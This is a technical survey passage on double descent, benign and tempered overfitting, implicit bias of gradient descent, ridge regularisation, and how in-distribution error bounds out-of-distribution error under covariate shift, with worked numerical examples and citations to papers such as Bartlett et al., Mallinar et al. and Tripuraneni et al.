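Large models have a greater advantage when small ones would leave out useful features. Belkin, Hsu and Xu fit a model to a random subset of the 100 available features. The part of the label that comes from the missing features acts as extra noise. With 40 examples, true coefficients whose squared length is 1, and a noise variance of 0.04, their formula gives a test error, noise included, of 1.04 with no features, 1.72 with 20 and about 25 with 38 or 42. The error then falls to 0.89 with 80 features and reaches its lowest value, 0.67, with all 100.

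That result depends on choosing features without regard to how useful they are. If the squared coefficients fall off as $1/j^2$ and the most useful features are added first, the same formula gives an error of about 0.12 with 14 features, compared with 0.67 with all 100. Belkin, Hsu and Xu call this selection "prescient". They contrast scientific work, where people often choose features carefully, to machine learning, where features are plentiful and individually weak.

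Unequal input variances can change the curve more. In one of Hastie and colleagues' models, a few hidden factors determine the label, and each feature is a noisy measurement of those factors. The inputs then vary most along the directions that carry the signal. Each extra feature measures the same factors again, so the measurement noise averages out. In their plots with 20 factors, the error falls everywhere past the threshold and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. If the true coefficients have no particular relation to the high-variance directions, the curve looks much like the equal-variance one.

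Random-feature models resemble the hidden-factor model, since every feature is a function of the same input. A larger model can also express more of the true relation, which leaves less unexplained signal to act as noise. But random nonlinear features do not guarantee that the second descent falls below the small model's error. Hastie and colleagues prove that if the nonlinearity has no linear component (a shifted absolute value, for instance) and the true coefficients are spread at random over the features, the error follows the equal-variance formula exactly. The lowest error in the second descent is then above the small model's error, as in the table.

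### Why gradient descent finds the shortest solution

Nobody has to ask for the minimum norm explicitly. Gradient descent on the squared loss repeats the step

$$\beta^{(k)} = \beta^{(k-1)} + t\,X^\top\big(\mathbf{y} - X\beta^{(k-1)}\big),$$

where $t$ is the step size. Each step adds some combination of the training inputs. If the coefficients start at zero, they remain a combination of the training inputs throughout, and only one exact fit has that form. Every other exact fit equals that one plus a component perpendicular to all the training inputs, so by Pythagoras it is longer. With a small enough step size, gradient descent therefore converges to the minimum-norm interpolator. This is its implicit bias, a preference that comes from the procedure and appears nowhere in the loss.

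For example, take a single training input $(1, 2)$ with label 5. The coefficients $(1,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(5,0)$ all fit it exactly. Gradient descent from zero moves along the direction $(1,2)$ and stops at $(1,2)$, the shortest solution. If it starts from $(2,-1)$, which is perpendicular to the input, it ends at $(3,1)$. The training example gives no information about this perpendicular component, so training leaves it unchanged.

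The result covers linear models, but it carries over to neural networks when training moves the weights so little that the network behaves almost linearly in them, known as lazy training. Hastie and colleagues stress that in general a network learns its features as well as its output weights, and that this could change how an exact fit behaves.

Gradient descent also converges slowly near the threshold, which can itself cause a peak in test error. Each step shrinks the gap to the solution along $v_i$ by a factor of $1 - \alpha d_i^2/n$, where $\alpha$ is the step size for the average loss. With 100 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, halving the gap in the slowest direction takes about 160 steps with 50 features and about 5,300 with 90. Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021), in *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, ran gradient descent on 20 examples with up to 100 features and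 no label noise. The error still peaked near the threshold, although the formula above has no peak when $\sigma^2 = 0$. They trace this peak to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the inputs' sample covariance, which is the smallest non-zero $d_i^2/n$ in the notation here.

### Ridge regularisation removes the peak

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared length of the coefficients:

$$\hat\beta_\lambda = \arg\min_b \left\{ \frac1n\|\mathbf{y} - Xb\|^2 + \lambda\|b\|^2 \right\} .$$

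As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, ridge regression approaches ordinary least squares below the threshold and the minimum-norm interpolator above it. With a positive $\lambda$, the fit multiplies the noise along $v_i$ by $d_i/(d_i^2 + n\lambda)$ instead of $1/d_i$, so the factor is near zero when $d_i$ is near zero. With 100 examples, 90 features and $\lambda = 0.225$, the factor in the direction with the smallest $d_i$ falls from about 1.95 to 0.02. The penalty also shrinks the true signal, so too large a $\lambda$ raises test error.

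For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the best choice is $\lambda = \sigma^2 g/r^2$. The last column of the table shows the result. The error rises smoothly from 0.18 to 0.92, and even at $g=1$, where the unpenalised fit has unbounded error, it is only 0.39. Hastie and colleagues also prove that one can find a suitable $\lambda$ without knowing $r^2$ or $\sigma^2$, by leaving out each training example in turn and predicting it from the rest. (Choosing $\lambda$ for shifted data is a separate problem, which the section on covariate shift takes up.)

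In the example with missing features, well-tuned ridge regression does best near the interpolation threshold, $g=1$, where the unpenalised fit is at its worst. So the peak is a property of the unpenalised fit, and the threshold is not inherently a bad model size. But in the hidden-factor model, the best penalty tends to zero at large $g$, even with noisy labels, because the measurement noise in the features already regularises the fit.

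### Where the fitted noise goes

Overfitting is benign when an interpolator's excess error approaches zero as the data grow, even though the model fits every noisy label. This does not happen in the equal-variance example, where no interpolator gets close to zero excess error. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when it does happen for the minimum-norm interpolator.

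Their conditions concern $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$, the variances of the inputs along their principal directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$). For the directions after the first $k$, they define two effective ranks, which have nothing to do with $r^2$ above:

$$r_k(\Sigma) = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i}{\mu_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k(\Sigma) = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\mu_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i^2} .$$

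Both count directions in a way that gives little weight to very weak ones. If $m$ directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal $m$. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ with $r_k(\Sigma) \ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant. It separates a few strong directions from a long tail of weak ones. With the largest variance scaled to 1, overfitting is benign if, as $n$ grows,

$$\frac{r_0(\Sigma)}{n} \to 0, \qquad \frac{k^*}{n} \to 0, \qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}(\Sigma)} \to 0 .$$

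In words, the total variance of the inputs must be small compared with $n$, the strong directions must be few compared with $n$, and the tail must contain far more than $n$ directions of roughly similar variance. Bartlett and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the excess error in which label noise contributes $\sigma^2\big(k^*/n + n/R_{k^*}(\Sigma)\big)$, up to constants. The last two conditions are therefore necessary as well as sufficient, and the first is very nearly necessary. The theorem assumes that the average label is a linear function of the input and that the inputs are built from independent components without heavy tails.

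Suppose there are 10,000 examples, ten strong directions of variance 1, and a million weak ones of variance 0.0001. If $b$ is below 100, then $k^* = 10$ and the three ratios are 0.011, 0.001 and 0.01.

The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 100, the sum of the weak variances, and the weak parts of different inputs are almost perpendicular. The model can therefore fit a label error $\varepsilon_i$ by adding a small multiple of example $i$'s weak part to the coefficients, with almost no effect on the fit to the other examples. These additions barely affect the prediction for a new input, because its weak part is almost perpendicular to all of them. By a rough calculation, they add a variance of about $n\sigma^2\sum\mu_i^2/(\sum\mu_i)^2 = \sigma^2 n/R_{k^*}$, where the sums run over the weak directions. This is $0.01\sigma^2$ here. Estimating the ten strong coefficients adds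 the usual $10\sigma^2/n$. The weak directions also act like a mild ridge penalty on the strong ones, shrinking the signal by about 1%. This shrinkage stays mild only if the total weak variance is small.

Equal variances cannot meet these conditions. With $p$ equal variances, $r_0 = R_0 = p$, so the first condition requires $p \ll n$ and the third requires $p \gg n$. Benign overfitting also requires the weak directions to stay weak in the test data, which matters when the input covariance changes (discussed in a later section).

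If the covariance stays fixed while the number of examples $n$ grows, overfitting is benign only under very restrictive conditions. For variances proportional to $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, Bartlett and colleagues show that overfitting is benign only if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$. If the number of dimensions grows faster than $n$, overfitting is benign for many more patterns of variance.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

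Many models that fit noisy data exactly are well short of optimal but still useful. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) therefore classifies learning methods by the limit of their in-distribution (ID) error as the number of examples grows. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest achievable value. It is catastrophic if the error grows without bound in regression, or approaches that of random guessing in classification. It is tempered if the limit lies between these extremes.

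Copying the label of the nearest training example is a case of tempered overfitting. If the classes are otherwise clear-cut but 10% of binary labels are flipped at random in both the training and test data, the copied label disagrees with the test label 18% of the time, while the best possible classifier errs 10% of the time. More data doesn't close this gap. A model exactly at the double-descent peak overfits catastrophically, as does a polynomial with as many coefficients as training examples.

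To test how deep networks overfit, Mallinar and colleagues trained a large image classifier to zero training error on photographs of animals and vehicles, with various fractions of the labels flipped. Test error rose with the fraction of flipped labels, and the increase persisted as the training set grew. In their experiments, overfitting was tempered in networks trained to interpolation and benign in those stopped early.

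This is consistent with the result of Bartlett and colleagues, because the two groups take different limits. Most proofs of benign overfitting let the dimension grow with the number of examples, whereas Mallinar and colleagues hold the task fixed and add data. In their analysis of kernel regression with variances that fall as $k^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha > 1$, the excess error from noise tends to $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$. This limit vanishes only as $\alpha$ approaches 1, the same narrow boundary that Bartlett and colleagues found. For some common kernels, the excess is roughly inversely proportional to the input dimension, so tempered overfitting may be hard to distinguish from benign overfitting in high dimensions.

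*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) collects similar results for neural networks. When two-layer networks are trained on a constant target with some labels flipped, overfitting is benign if the input dimension is at least of order $n^2\log n$, but only tempered in one dimension. For 1,000 examples, $n^2\log n$ is about seven million, ignoring constants. In another result, overfitting by minimum-norm networks with one-dimensional inputs is tempered under absolute error but catastrophic under squared error, so the type of overfitting can depend on the loss.

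*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes the difference between benign and tempered overfitting in terms of information. Every interpolator memorises the same amount of label noise, $n$ times the uncertainty that remains in a label once the input is known. Whether overfitting is benign or tempered depends on how much of that noise appears in predictions at new inputs.

### Other norms

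Gradient descent tends to find solutions with a small Euclidean norm, but other optimisers can minimise other norms. In some settings Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, finds the exact fit whose largest absolute coefficient is smallest. Work from 2026 extends the theory of benign overfitting to the norms $\|w\|_q = (\sum_j |w_j|^q)^{1/q}$, where $q=2$ gives the Euclidean norm, $q=1$ the sum of absolute values and $q=\infty$ the largest absolute coefficient.

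Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, consider $k$ strong directions and $N$ weak ones of variance $s^2$, with the signal confined to the strong ones. For any $q > 1$ they prove that overfitting is benign if $k$ is much smaller than $n$ and

$$s^2 N^{2/q'} k^{\max(2/q-1,\,0)} \ll n \ll N^{\min(2/q',\,1)}, \qquad \text{where } \frac1q + \frac1{q'} = 1 .$$

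For the Euclidean norm this reduces to $s^2N \ll n \ll N$. The example with a million weak directions satisfies this condition, since $100 \ll 10{,}000 \ll 1{,}000{,}000$. With $q=1.2$, the right-hand side becomes $N^{1/3} = 100$, so 10,000 examples are far too many. With $q=\infty$, the left-hand side becomes 100 million, so 10,000 examples are far too few. The guarantee no longer applies in these two cases, but overfitting might still be benign because the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. Whether the guarantee applies can depend on the optimiser even when the data are the same.

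The result fails at $q=1$. Barzilai and Shamir construct well-behaved inputs, with each feature randomly set to plus or minus a constant, for which the excess error of the minimum-norm fit grows at least as fast as $\sigma^2\log n$. Earlier positive results for $q=1$ had assumed normally distributed inputs.

*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) covers all finite $q > 1$ under several weaker assumptions about the inputs. It also describes an earlier result for a signal that depends on a single feature. With $q=1$, the excess error falls only as $\sigma^2/\log n$, whereas with $q$ slightly above 1 it can get close to $\sigma^2/n$. One would expect $q=1$ to suit this signal best, since that norm favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients. This strong preference helps to find the signal, but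 it also leaves few coefficients among which to spread the noise.

### Does deep learning need its own theory?

Wilson argues that it does not, at least for double descent, benign overfitting and the success of very large models. On this view a soft preference for simple solutions explains all three, and old theory already covers it. One such result applies to any countable set of hypotheses $h$ and any prior $P(h)$, a weighting of the hypotheses chosen before seeing the data. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

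$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac1\delta}{2n}} ,$$

where $R(h)$ is the ID error and $\hat R(h)$ the training error. The bound depends on the weight of the hypothesis that training finds, and the number of alternatives doesn't enter it. If the prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions, one can replace $\log(1/P(h))$ with roughly the size of the compressed model in bits, times $\log 2$. A classifier that fits 50,000 examples exactly and compresses to 10,000 bits then has an ID error of at most about 26%, with 95% probability. For a real network with millions of parameters, Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

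On this account, extra parameters below the threshold mainly help the model fit the data. Above the threshold, a growing share of the parameter settings that fit the data exactly are flat, meaning that small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Training is then more likely to reach a flat solution, and flat solutions compress well. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks can take less memory to store after training than smaller ones. He also cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalised competitively with trained ones. The implicit bias of the optimiser may therefore matter less in deep networks than in linear regression.

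Wilson also reproduces the phenomena in simple models. With the penalty on higher powers described earlier, a 150th-degree polynomial describes structured data reasonably well and can also fit pure noise exactly. But he uses "benign overfitting" more loosely than Bartlett and colleagues do. In his CIFAR-10 example, accuracy falls steadily as the number of wrong labels rises, which looks more like what Mallinar and colleagues call tempered overfitting.

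*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) objects to explanations of this kind. Classical theory proves that choosing from a simple class of models keeps training error close to in-distribution error. In the newer explanations, simplicity is instead a property of one particular model, such as a small norm or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects such a property to good generalisation, so calling it simplicity hides a substantive assumption.

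Wilson's bound holds for any prior fixed in advance, even one that favours complicated functions, so it is not the missing theorem. It is informative only when some hypothesis with a high prior weight also fits the data, and whether one does depends on the data. Wilson partly acknowledges this when he cites evidence that both real data and neural networks tend towards short descriptions.

The linear example supports the objection. At $g=10$ the minimum-norm interpolator has the shortest coefficient vector in the table, with a squared length of 0.13, but its excess error of 0.93 is barely lower than that of predicting zero every time. Choosing the shortest vector works well in the hidden-factor model because the signal there lies along the directions in which the inputs vary most.

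## How far error on familiar data limits error on shifted data

A low ID error does limit OOD error, as long as no kind of example becomes too much more common. Let $p(x,y)$ and $q(x,y)$ be the probability densities of the training distribution $P$ and the new distribution $Q$, and suppose that no example is more than $C$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$. If the loss is never negative, then

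$$R_Q(h) = \int \ell(h(x),y)\,q(x,y)\,dx\,dy \;\le\; \int \ell(h(x),y)\,C\,p(x,y)\,dx\,dy = C\,R_P(h) .$$

*Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) calls this a folklore guarantee. Both densities integrate to 1, so $C$ is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if there is no shift. Under covariate shift the label probabilities cancel, so $C$ is the largest ratio of the two input densities.

A model with an ID error of 1% may be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of the data. If the shifted data contain only that group, $C$ is 100 and the model is always wrong, so the bound holds with equality. If the group grows to 10% of the data, $C$ is 10 and the error is 10%, again the most the bound allows. Another model with the same ID error might be wrong about 1% of each group, and its error would stay at 1% under any mix of the groups.

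In the second descent, a larger model can have a lower ceiling on its OOD error than a smaller one and still do worse. Suppose a small model errs on 4% of every group, while a large one gets every example wrong in a group that makes up 2% of the training data and makes no other errors. If that group grows to 10% of the shifted data, $C$ is 5. The ceiling is then 10% for the large model and 20% for the small one, but their actual error rates are 10% and 4%.

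One can't improve on $C$ without knowing more about the model than its ID error. *Compositionality in Time Series* (2025) gives a theorem for covariate shift in which a bounded density ratio is equivalent to a bound on the error of every predictor. (The equivalence needs a class of predictors flexible enough to put its errors anywhere.)

Unfortunately, $C$ is often infinite. *Engression* (2023) points out that a bounded ratio implies that every input in the new data could also have occurred in training. The cubic fitted to inputs between 0 and 1 has no guarantee at $x=1.5$, however low its ID error. A model may still do well on such inputs, but a guarantee requires a further assumption. For example, if rotating an image changes neither the true output nor, by design, the model's prediction, the model's error on rotated images equals its error on the originals.

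Even a mild shift can make $C$ useless when there are many features. If 784 independent, normally distributed features, as many as an MNIST image has pixels, each have variance 1 in training and 0.9 after the shift, $C$ is about $10^{18}$. If every variance instead rises to 1.1, $C$ is infinite because $q/p$ grows without limit far from the centre. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) also uses a weaker condition, that the average of $(q/p)^2$ over the training distribution is at most some $V^2$. For a loss of 0 or 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $R_Q \le V\sqrt{R_P}$. With variances of 1.1, $V$ is about 7.2, so an ID error of 1% limits OOD error to 72%, and one of 0.01% limits it to about 7%.

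One could estimate OOD error directly by multiplying each loss on held-out familiar data by the ratio $q/p$, but this ratio is usually unknown. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) also cites evidence that such corrections are fragile even under seemingly minor shifts.

### The same coefficient error under two covariances

For linear models we can be much more precise. Let $e = \hat\beta - \beta$ be the difference between the estimated and true coefficients. Leaving label noise aside, the prediction at an input $x$ is off by $x^\top e$. If the inputs have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, the average squared error is

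$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top e)^2\big] = e^\top \Sigma\, e .$$

Under covariate shift, the true coefficients and the trained model stay the same, so the difference between them, $e$, does too. Only the covariance changes, to $\Sigma_*$, which weights $e$ differently and makes the error $e^\top \Sigma_*\, e$.

Suppose there are two features, with $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.0001)$ and $e = (0.01,\,1)$. The second coefficient is badly wrong, but the second feature hardly varies, so the ID error is $0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002$. If both features have variance 1 in the new data, $\Sigma_*$ is the identity and the error is $0.0001 + 1$, or about 5,000 times the ID error. A second model with $e = (0.0141,\,0)$ has practically the same ID error, and its error does not change after the shift. No amount of test data from the training distribution would show which of the two models to prefer.

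The linear counterpart of $C$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma^{-1/2}\Sigma_*\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which is the largest factor by which the shift can multiply any linear model's error. It is 10,000 in this example. In the example with 784 features it is 0.9 or 1.1, although $C$ was enormous or infinite, because a linear model can't concentrate its errors in a small region of the input space. If a feature has no variance in training but some in the new data, this factor is infinite too.

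Training error is no substitute for data from the new distribution. In ridge regression, the expected test error can be a known multiple of the training error, but according to *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024), the two are generally no longer proportional when the test covariance differs from the training covariance.

Under concept shift, the true coefficients change to $\beta_*$, so $e$ becomes $\hat\beta - \beta_*$. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, call this regression shift and analyse it separately from a change in covariance.

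### Why extra parameters sharpen the problem

In the earlier example, the single training input is $(1,2)$ with label 5. If $P$ produces only multiples of this input, with labels scaled in proportion, the three exact fits $(1,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(5,0)$ also have zero ID error. But they predict 0, 5 and 10 for the new input $(2,-1)$, so the prediction there depends entirely on the inductive bias, which here is the starting point of gradient descent.

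With $p$ coefficients and $n < p$ training examples, the coefficients can change in at least $p-n$ independent directions without affecting any training prediction. Some of these changes would noticeably change predictions on held-out data, because new draws from $P$ vary in directions that the training sample missed. Others lie along directions in which $P$ itself barely varies, so neither training nor an ordinary test constrains the model there.

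A smaller model isn't necessarily safer under shift. Just below the interpolation threshold, label noise causes large coefficient errors in the directions where the training inputs barely vary, and a shift that adds variance in those directions increases the resulting prediction error. The minimum-norm interpolator of a much larger model may have smaller coefficient errors there, or it may have left out a true coefficient that matters after the shift.

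### Models that differ only in their random seed

Deep networks usually start from random weights and see their training examples in random order, both set by a number called the seed. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first posted in 2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues varied the seed to look for models that perform equally well on held-out familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. They called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many such models.

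They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was 75.9%, give or take 0.11 points. Accuracy varied far more on ImageNet-C, which contains the test photographs with blur, pixelation and other corruptions. They ran similar comparisons with 30 copies of BiT, a larger image model, and 100 fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT.

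Another experiment by D'Amour and colleagues used 1,000 genetic risk scores, which predict a trait from a person's DNA. Neighbouring genetic variants often occur together, so a score can use one or another with little effect on its accuracy in the training population. The variants may not occur together in the same way in other populations, where the choice would matter more. These scores are linear models, so underspecification doesn't require a deep network. D'Amour and colleagues also analysed random-feature interpolators with equal in-distribution error, and found that a shift aimed at one of them could leave it with about three times the error.

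A recent speech-recognition experiment found the same pattern. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a model with a two-billion-parameter decoder on 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings, using six seeds. The word error rate on held-out audiobooks varied by 0.04 points between seeds. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the audiobooks did worst there. All six runs started from identical weights, so the differences came from later randomness, such as the order of the data. With an eight-billion-parameter version and three seeds, the spreads were 0.06 and 2.66 points. (One can't conclude that the larger model is more stable, since three runs will usually span a narrower range than six.)

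More data helped only in some cases. Ginjala and colleagues looked mainly at gaps in error between demographic groups, and the effect of the seed on these gaps mostly shrank when they increased the data from 460 to 960 hours and included harder recordings. But the earlier increase from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech had increased the variation between seeds by a factor of 1.37.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, investigated why models that perform similarly on familiar data can differ so much on shifted data. They trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. Each model first learned geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without seeing their coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the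 world, and tested it on angles that mixed the two groups. Pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band and median ID accuracy after fine-tuning was 89%, but accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%.

In-distribution (ID) measures partly predicted mixed-group accuracy. ID accuracy correlated with it at 0.51, and lower pretraining loss also went with better results. But only two of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss reached 30% on mixed groups, about what one would expect from picking models at random.

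Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal maps of the cities. When they trained two poor models to copy the internal activations of a good one, mixed-group accuracy rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to copy the good model's outputs made the outputs more alike but left mixed-group accuracy at about 7%. This is fairly direct evidence that a model's behaviour on familiar data does not always determine the internal maps that shape its behaviour elsewhere. The copying result also held in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

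None of these experiments shows that the spread between seeds grows with model size. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds for language models with 1.3 billion parameters, although their perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, was relatively stable. But *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained from different seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. This finding concerns agreement on the next token, not accuracy under a shift, but it counts against the idea that more parameters must mean more arbitrary differences.

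### Kernel regression and the overlap of two distributions

When we know a model's inductive bias exactly, we can calculate the out-of-distribution error it leads to. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) did this for kernel regression in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, deriving its average error when the training and test inputs come from different distributions. Kernel regression is linear regression on a large, possibly infinite, set of features, and very wide networks in the lazy-training regime behave like it.

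They wrote the true function as $\sum_j a_j\phi_j(x)$, where the functions $\phi_j$ are uncorrelated and have unit mean square under the training distribution. Each has an eigenvalue $\eta_j$, and functions with large eigenvalues take the fewest examples to learn. With $n$ examples, the fit recovers on average a fraction $n\eta_j/(n\eta_j+\kappa)$ of $a_j$, where $\kappa$ is an effective penalty that depends on the training data and the ridge penalty. The test distribution enters only through an overlap matrix

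$$O_{jk} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\phi_j(x)\,\phi_k(x)\big],$$

which is the identity if there is no shift. For linear regression it is the matrix $\Sigma^{-1/2}\Sigma_*\Sigma^{-1/2}$ from above, up to a rotation. If $b_j = \kappa a_j/(n\eta_j+\kappa)$ is the part of $a_j$ that the fit misses on average, the excess error is

$$\sum_{j,k} O_{jk}\, b_j b_k \;+\; \frac{s_Q}{1-s_P}\Big(\sigma^2 + \sum_j b_j^2\Big), \qquad s_Q = \sum_j O_{jj}\,\frac{n\eta_j^2}{(n\eta_j+\kappa)^2},$$

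where $s_P$ is the same sum with every $O_{jj}$ equal to 1. The first term is the squared bias and the second the variance. Error is high if the new data give a lot of weight to functions that the model has learned badly, and low if they give weight mostly to those it has learned well.

The double-descent peak comes from the denominator $1-s_P$, which approaches zero at the threshold when there is no ridge penalty. Since $s_P$ depends only on the training distribution, a covariate shift in the test data can change the height of the peak but not the number of examples at which it occurs.

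A shift can also reduce error. Canatar and colleagues trained on 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines, all equally likely, then used the formula to find test-time weightings of the same images that it predicted would lower error and others that it predicted would raise it. Trained networks with 2,000 units per hidden layer matched the predictions closely. The longer they searched for a favourable weighting, the more it concentrated on a single image that the model already predicted well.

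Changing the training distribution moves the peak. In a linear example with 120 input dimensions and noisy labels, the peak came at about 120 examples when the training inputs varied in every dimension and at about 40 when they varied in only 40. In the second case, the fit leaves the coefficients of the other 80 dimensions at zero. If any of those true coefficients are not zero and the new inputs vary in the corresponding dimensions, some error remains however many examples are added. Restricting the training inputs can still help when data are scarce. In a noiseless version where the label depended strongly on 40 dimensions and weakly on 20 more, training on inputs that varied only in the 40 worked better when there were fewer than 60 examples.

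Kernel regression also shows that an infinite $C$ need not mean a large error. In one experiment, a periodic function was fitted with a fixed set of waves, using training inputs from a limited interval. The fit was accurate inside the interval once there were as many examples as waves. It became accurate outside the interval too, but only with about 250 times as many examples as waves.

The formula relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and it applies to neural networks only when they behave like kernel methods. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to models that infer a linear relation from examples in their input. They derived an exact error formula for a simplified transformer whose pretraining and test tasks have different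 covariances. The measure of task alignment they obtained from this formula also predicted the performance of ordinary nonlinear transformers. More varied pretraining tasks could lower or raise the test error, depending on how well they matched the test tasks.

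## Covariate shift in random-feature models, where extra parameters help

The formula of Canatar and colleagues describes kernel machines, which behave like random-feature models of infinite width, so it can't show how error changes as a model gets wider. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) calculated the error under covariate shift for any width. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, widening a model past the interpolation threshold never raises its OOD error. For shifts they define as hard, the extra width never increases the robustness gap either.

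In this setup, the training inputs have $d$ dimensions and are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. The new inputs are normally distributed with covariance $\Sigma_*$. Each training label is a linear function of the input plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the true coefficients are random, with no preferred direction. The model has $N$ random features, built with a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Least squares, with or without a ridge penalty, fits the output weights to $n$ training examples.

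Tripuraneni and colleagues let $n$, $d$ and $N$ grow together in fixed proportions. The error then converges to a value they could calculate exactly, and simulations with 512 input dimensions agreed well with it. Assuming a linear target is less restrictive than it looks, because in this limit a random-feature model can learn only the linear part of any target, and the rest acts like label noise.

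### Easier and harder shifts

Let $v_1, v_2, \dots$ be the principal directions of the training inputs and $\mu_i$ the variance of those inputs along $v_i$. The overlap coefficient

$$\mu^*_i = v_i^\top \Sigma_*\, v_i$$

is the variance of the new inputs along the same direction. For ordinary least squares on the inputs themselves, with $d < n-1$, the expected excess error on the new inputs is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}\cdot\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\mu^*_i}{\mu_i} .$$

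Only the average of the ratios $\mu^*_i/\mu_i$ depends on the shift, and it equals 1 when there is none.

Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with a two-level covariance. Suppose a third of the $\mu_i$ are 2 and two thirds are 1/2, so that the average variance is 1. If the new inputs have variance 1 in every direction, the average ratio is $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac23\cdot 2 = 1.5$, so the error is 1.5 times the ID error. The new inputs can also have even more of their variance in the high-variance directions than the training inputs did. Squaring the variances and rescaling them to an average of 1 (a "shift power" of 2) gives 8/3 and 1/6. The average ratio is then about 0.67, so the error is a third lower than the ID error.

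With 100 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, the ID error is 0.38 with 60 dimensions and 2.5 with 90. Equal test variances raise the ID errors to 0.58 and 3.75, while a shift power of 2 lowers the ID errors to 0.26 and 1.67. Each shift multiplies the whole curve by a constant, so it does not move the peak. The robustness gap peaks at the same place, and under equal test variances it is 0.19 with 60 dimensions and 1.25 with 90.

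They define shift B as harder than shift A if B's average test variance is at least as large as A's and the ratio of A's overlap coefficients to B's never decreases as $\mu_i$ increases. B therefore moves the test data towards directions in which the training data varied little. A shift is hard if it is harder than having no shift, and easy if having no shift is harder. In the two-level example, equal test variances give a hard shift and a shift power of 2 gives an easy one.

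Many pairs of shifts can't be ranked under this definition, because each is worse than the other in some directions. Tripuraneni and colleagues give an example with four levels of variance (0.6, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04), in which two shifts assign the same four values to the directions in different orders. Which of the two does more damage depends on the width of the model.

### What extra width does past the threshold

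For random features without a ridge penalty, the error formula has a simple form once $N > n$:

$$\text{error} = a + b\,\frac{n}{N-n} .$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on the data, the activation function and the shift, but not on the width. Test error therefore peaks at $N = n$ and falls as $N$ increases further, with or without a shift.

The form of $b$ explains the effect of a shift. On average, the fitted model misses a fraction $w_i$ of the true coefficient along $v_i$, where

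$$w_i = \frac{d/n}{d/n + x\mu_i}$$

and $x$ is a positive number that depends only on the training distribution, the ratio $d/n$ and the activation function. The fraction is smallest where the training inputs vary most. If training and test inputs have the same average variance, $b$ is proportional to

$$\omega + \frac1d\sum_i \mu^*_i\, w_i ,$$

where $\omega$ measures how nonlinear the activation function is. It is zero for a linear function and about 0.36 for ReLU when the average input variance is 1. A hard shift puts more test variance where $w_i$ is large, so it raises $b$.

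The table gives the formula's results for the two-level example, with ReLU features, half as many input dimensions as training examples, and a noise variance of 0.1. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1 in every column.

| $N/n$ | ID error | OOD error, equal test variances (hard) | Robustness gap, hard shift | OOD error, shift power 2 (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.14 | 3.62 | 0.48 | 2.82 |
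| 2 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 11 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| No limit | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

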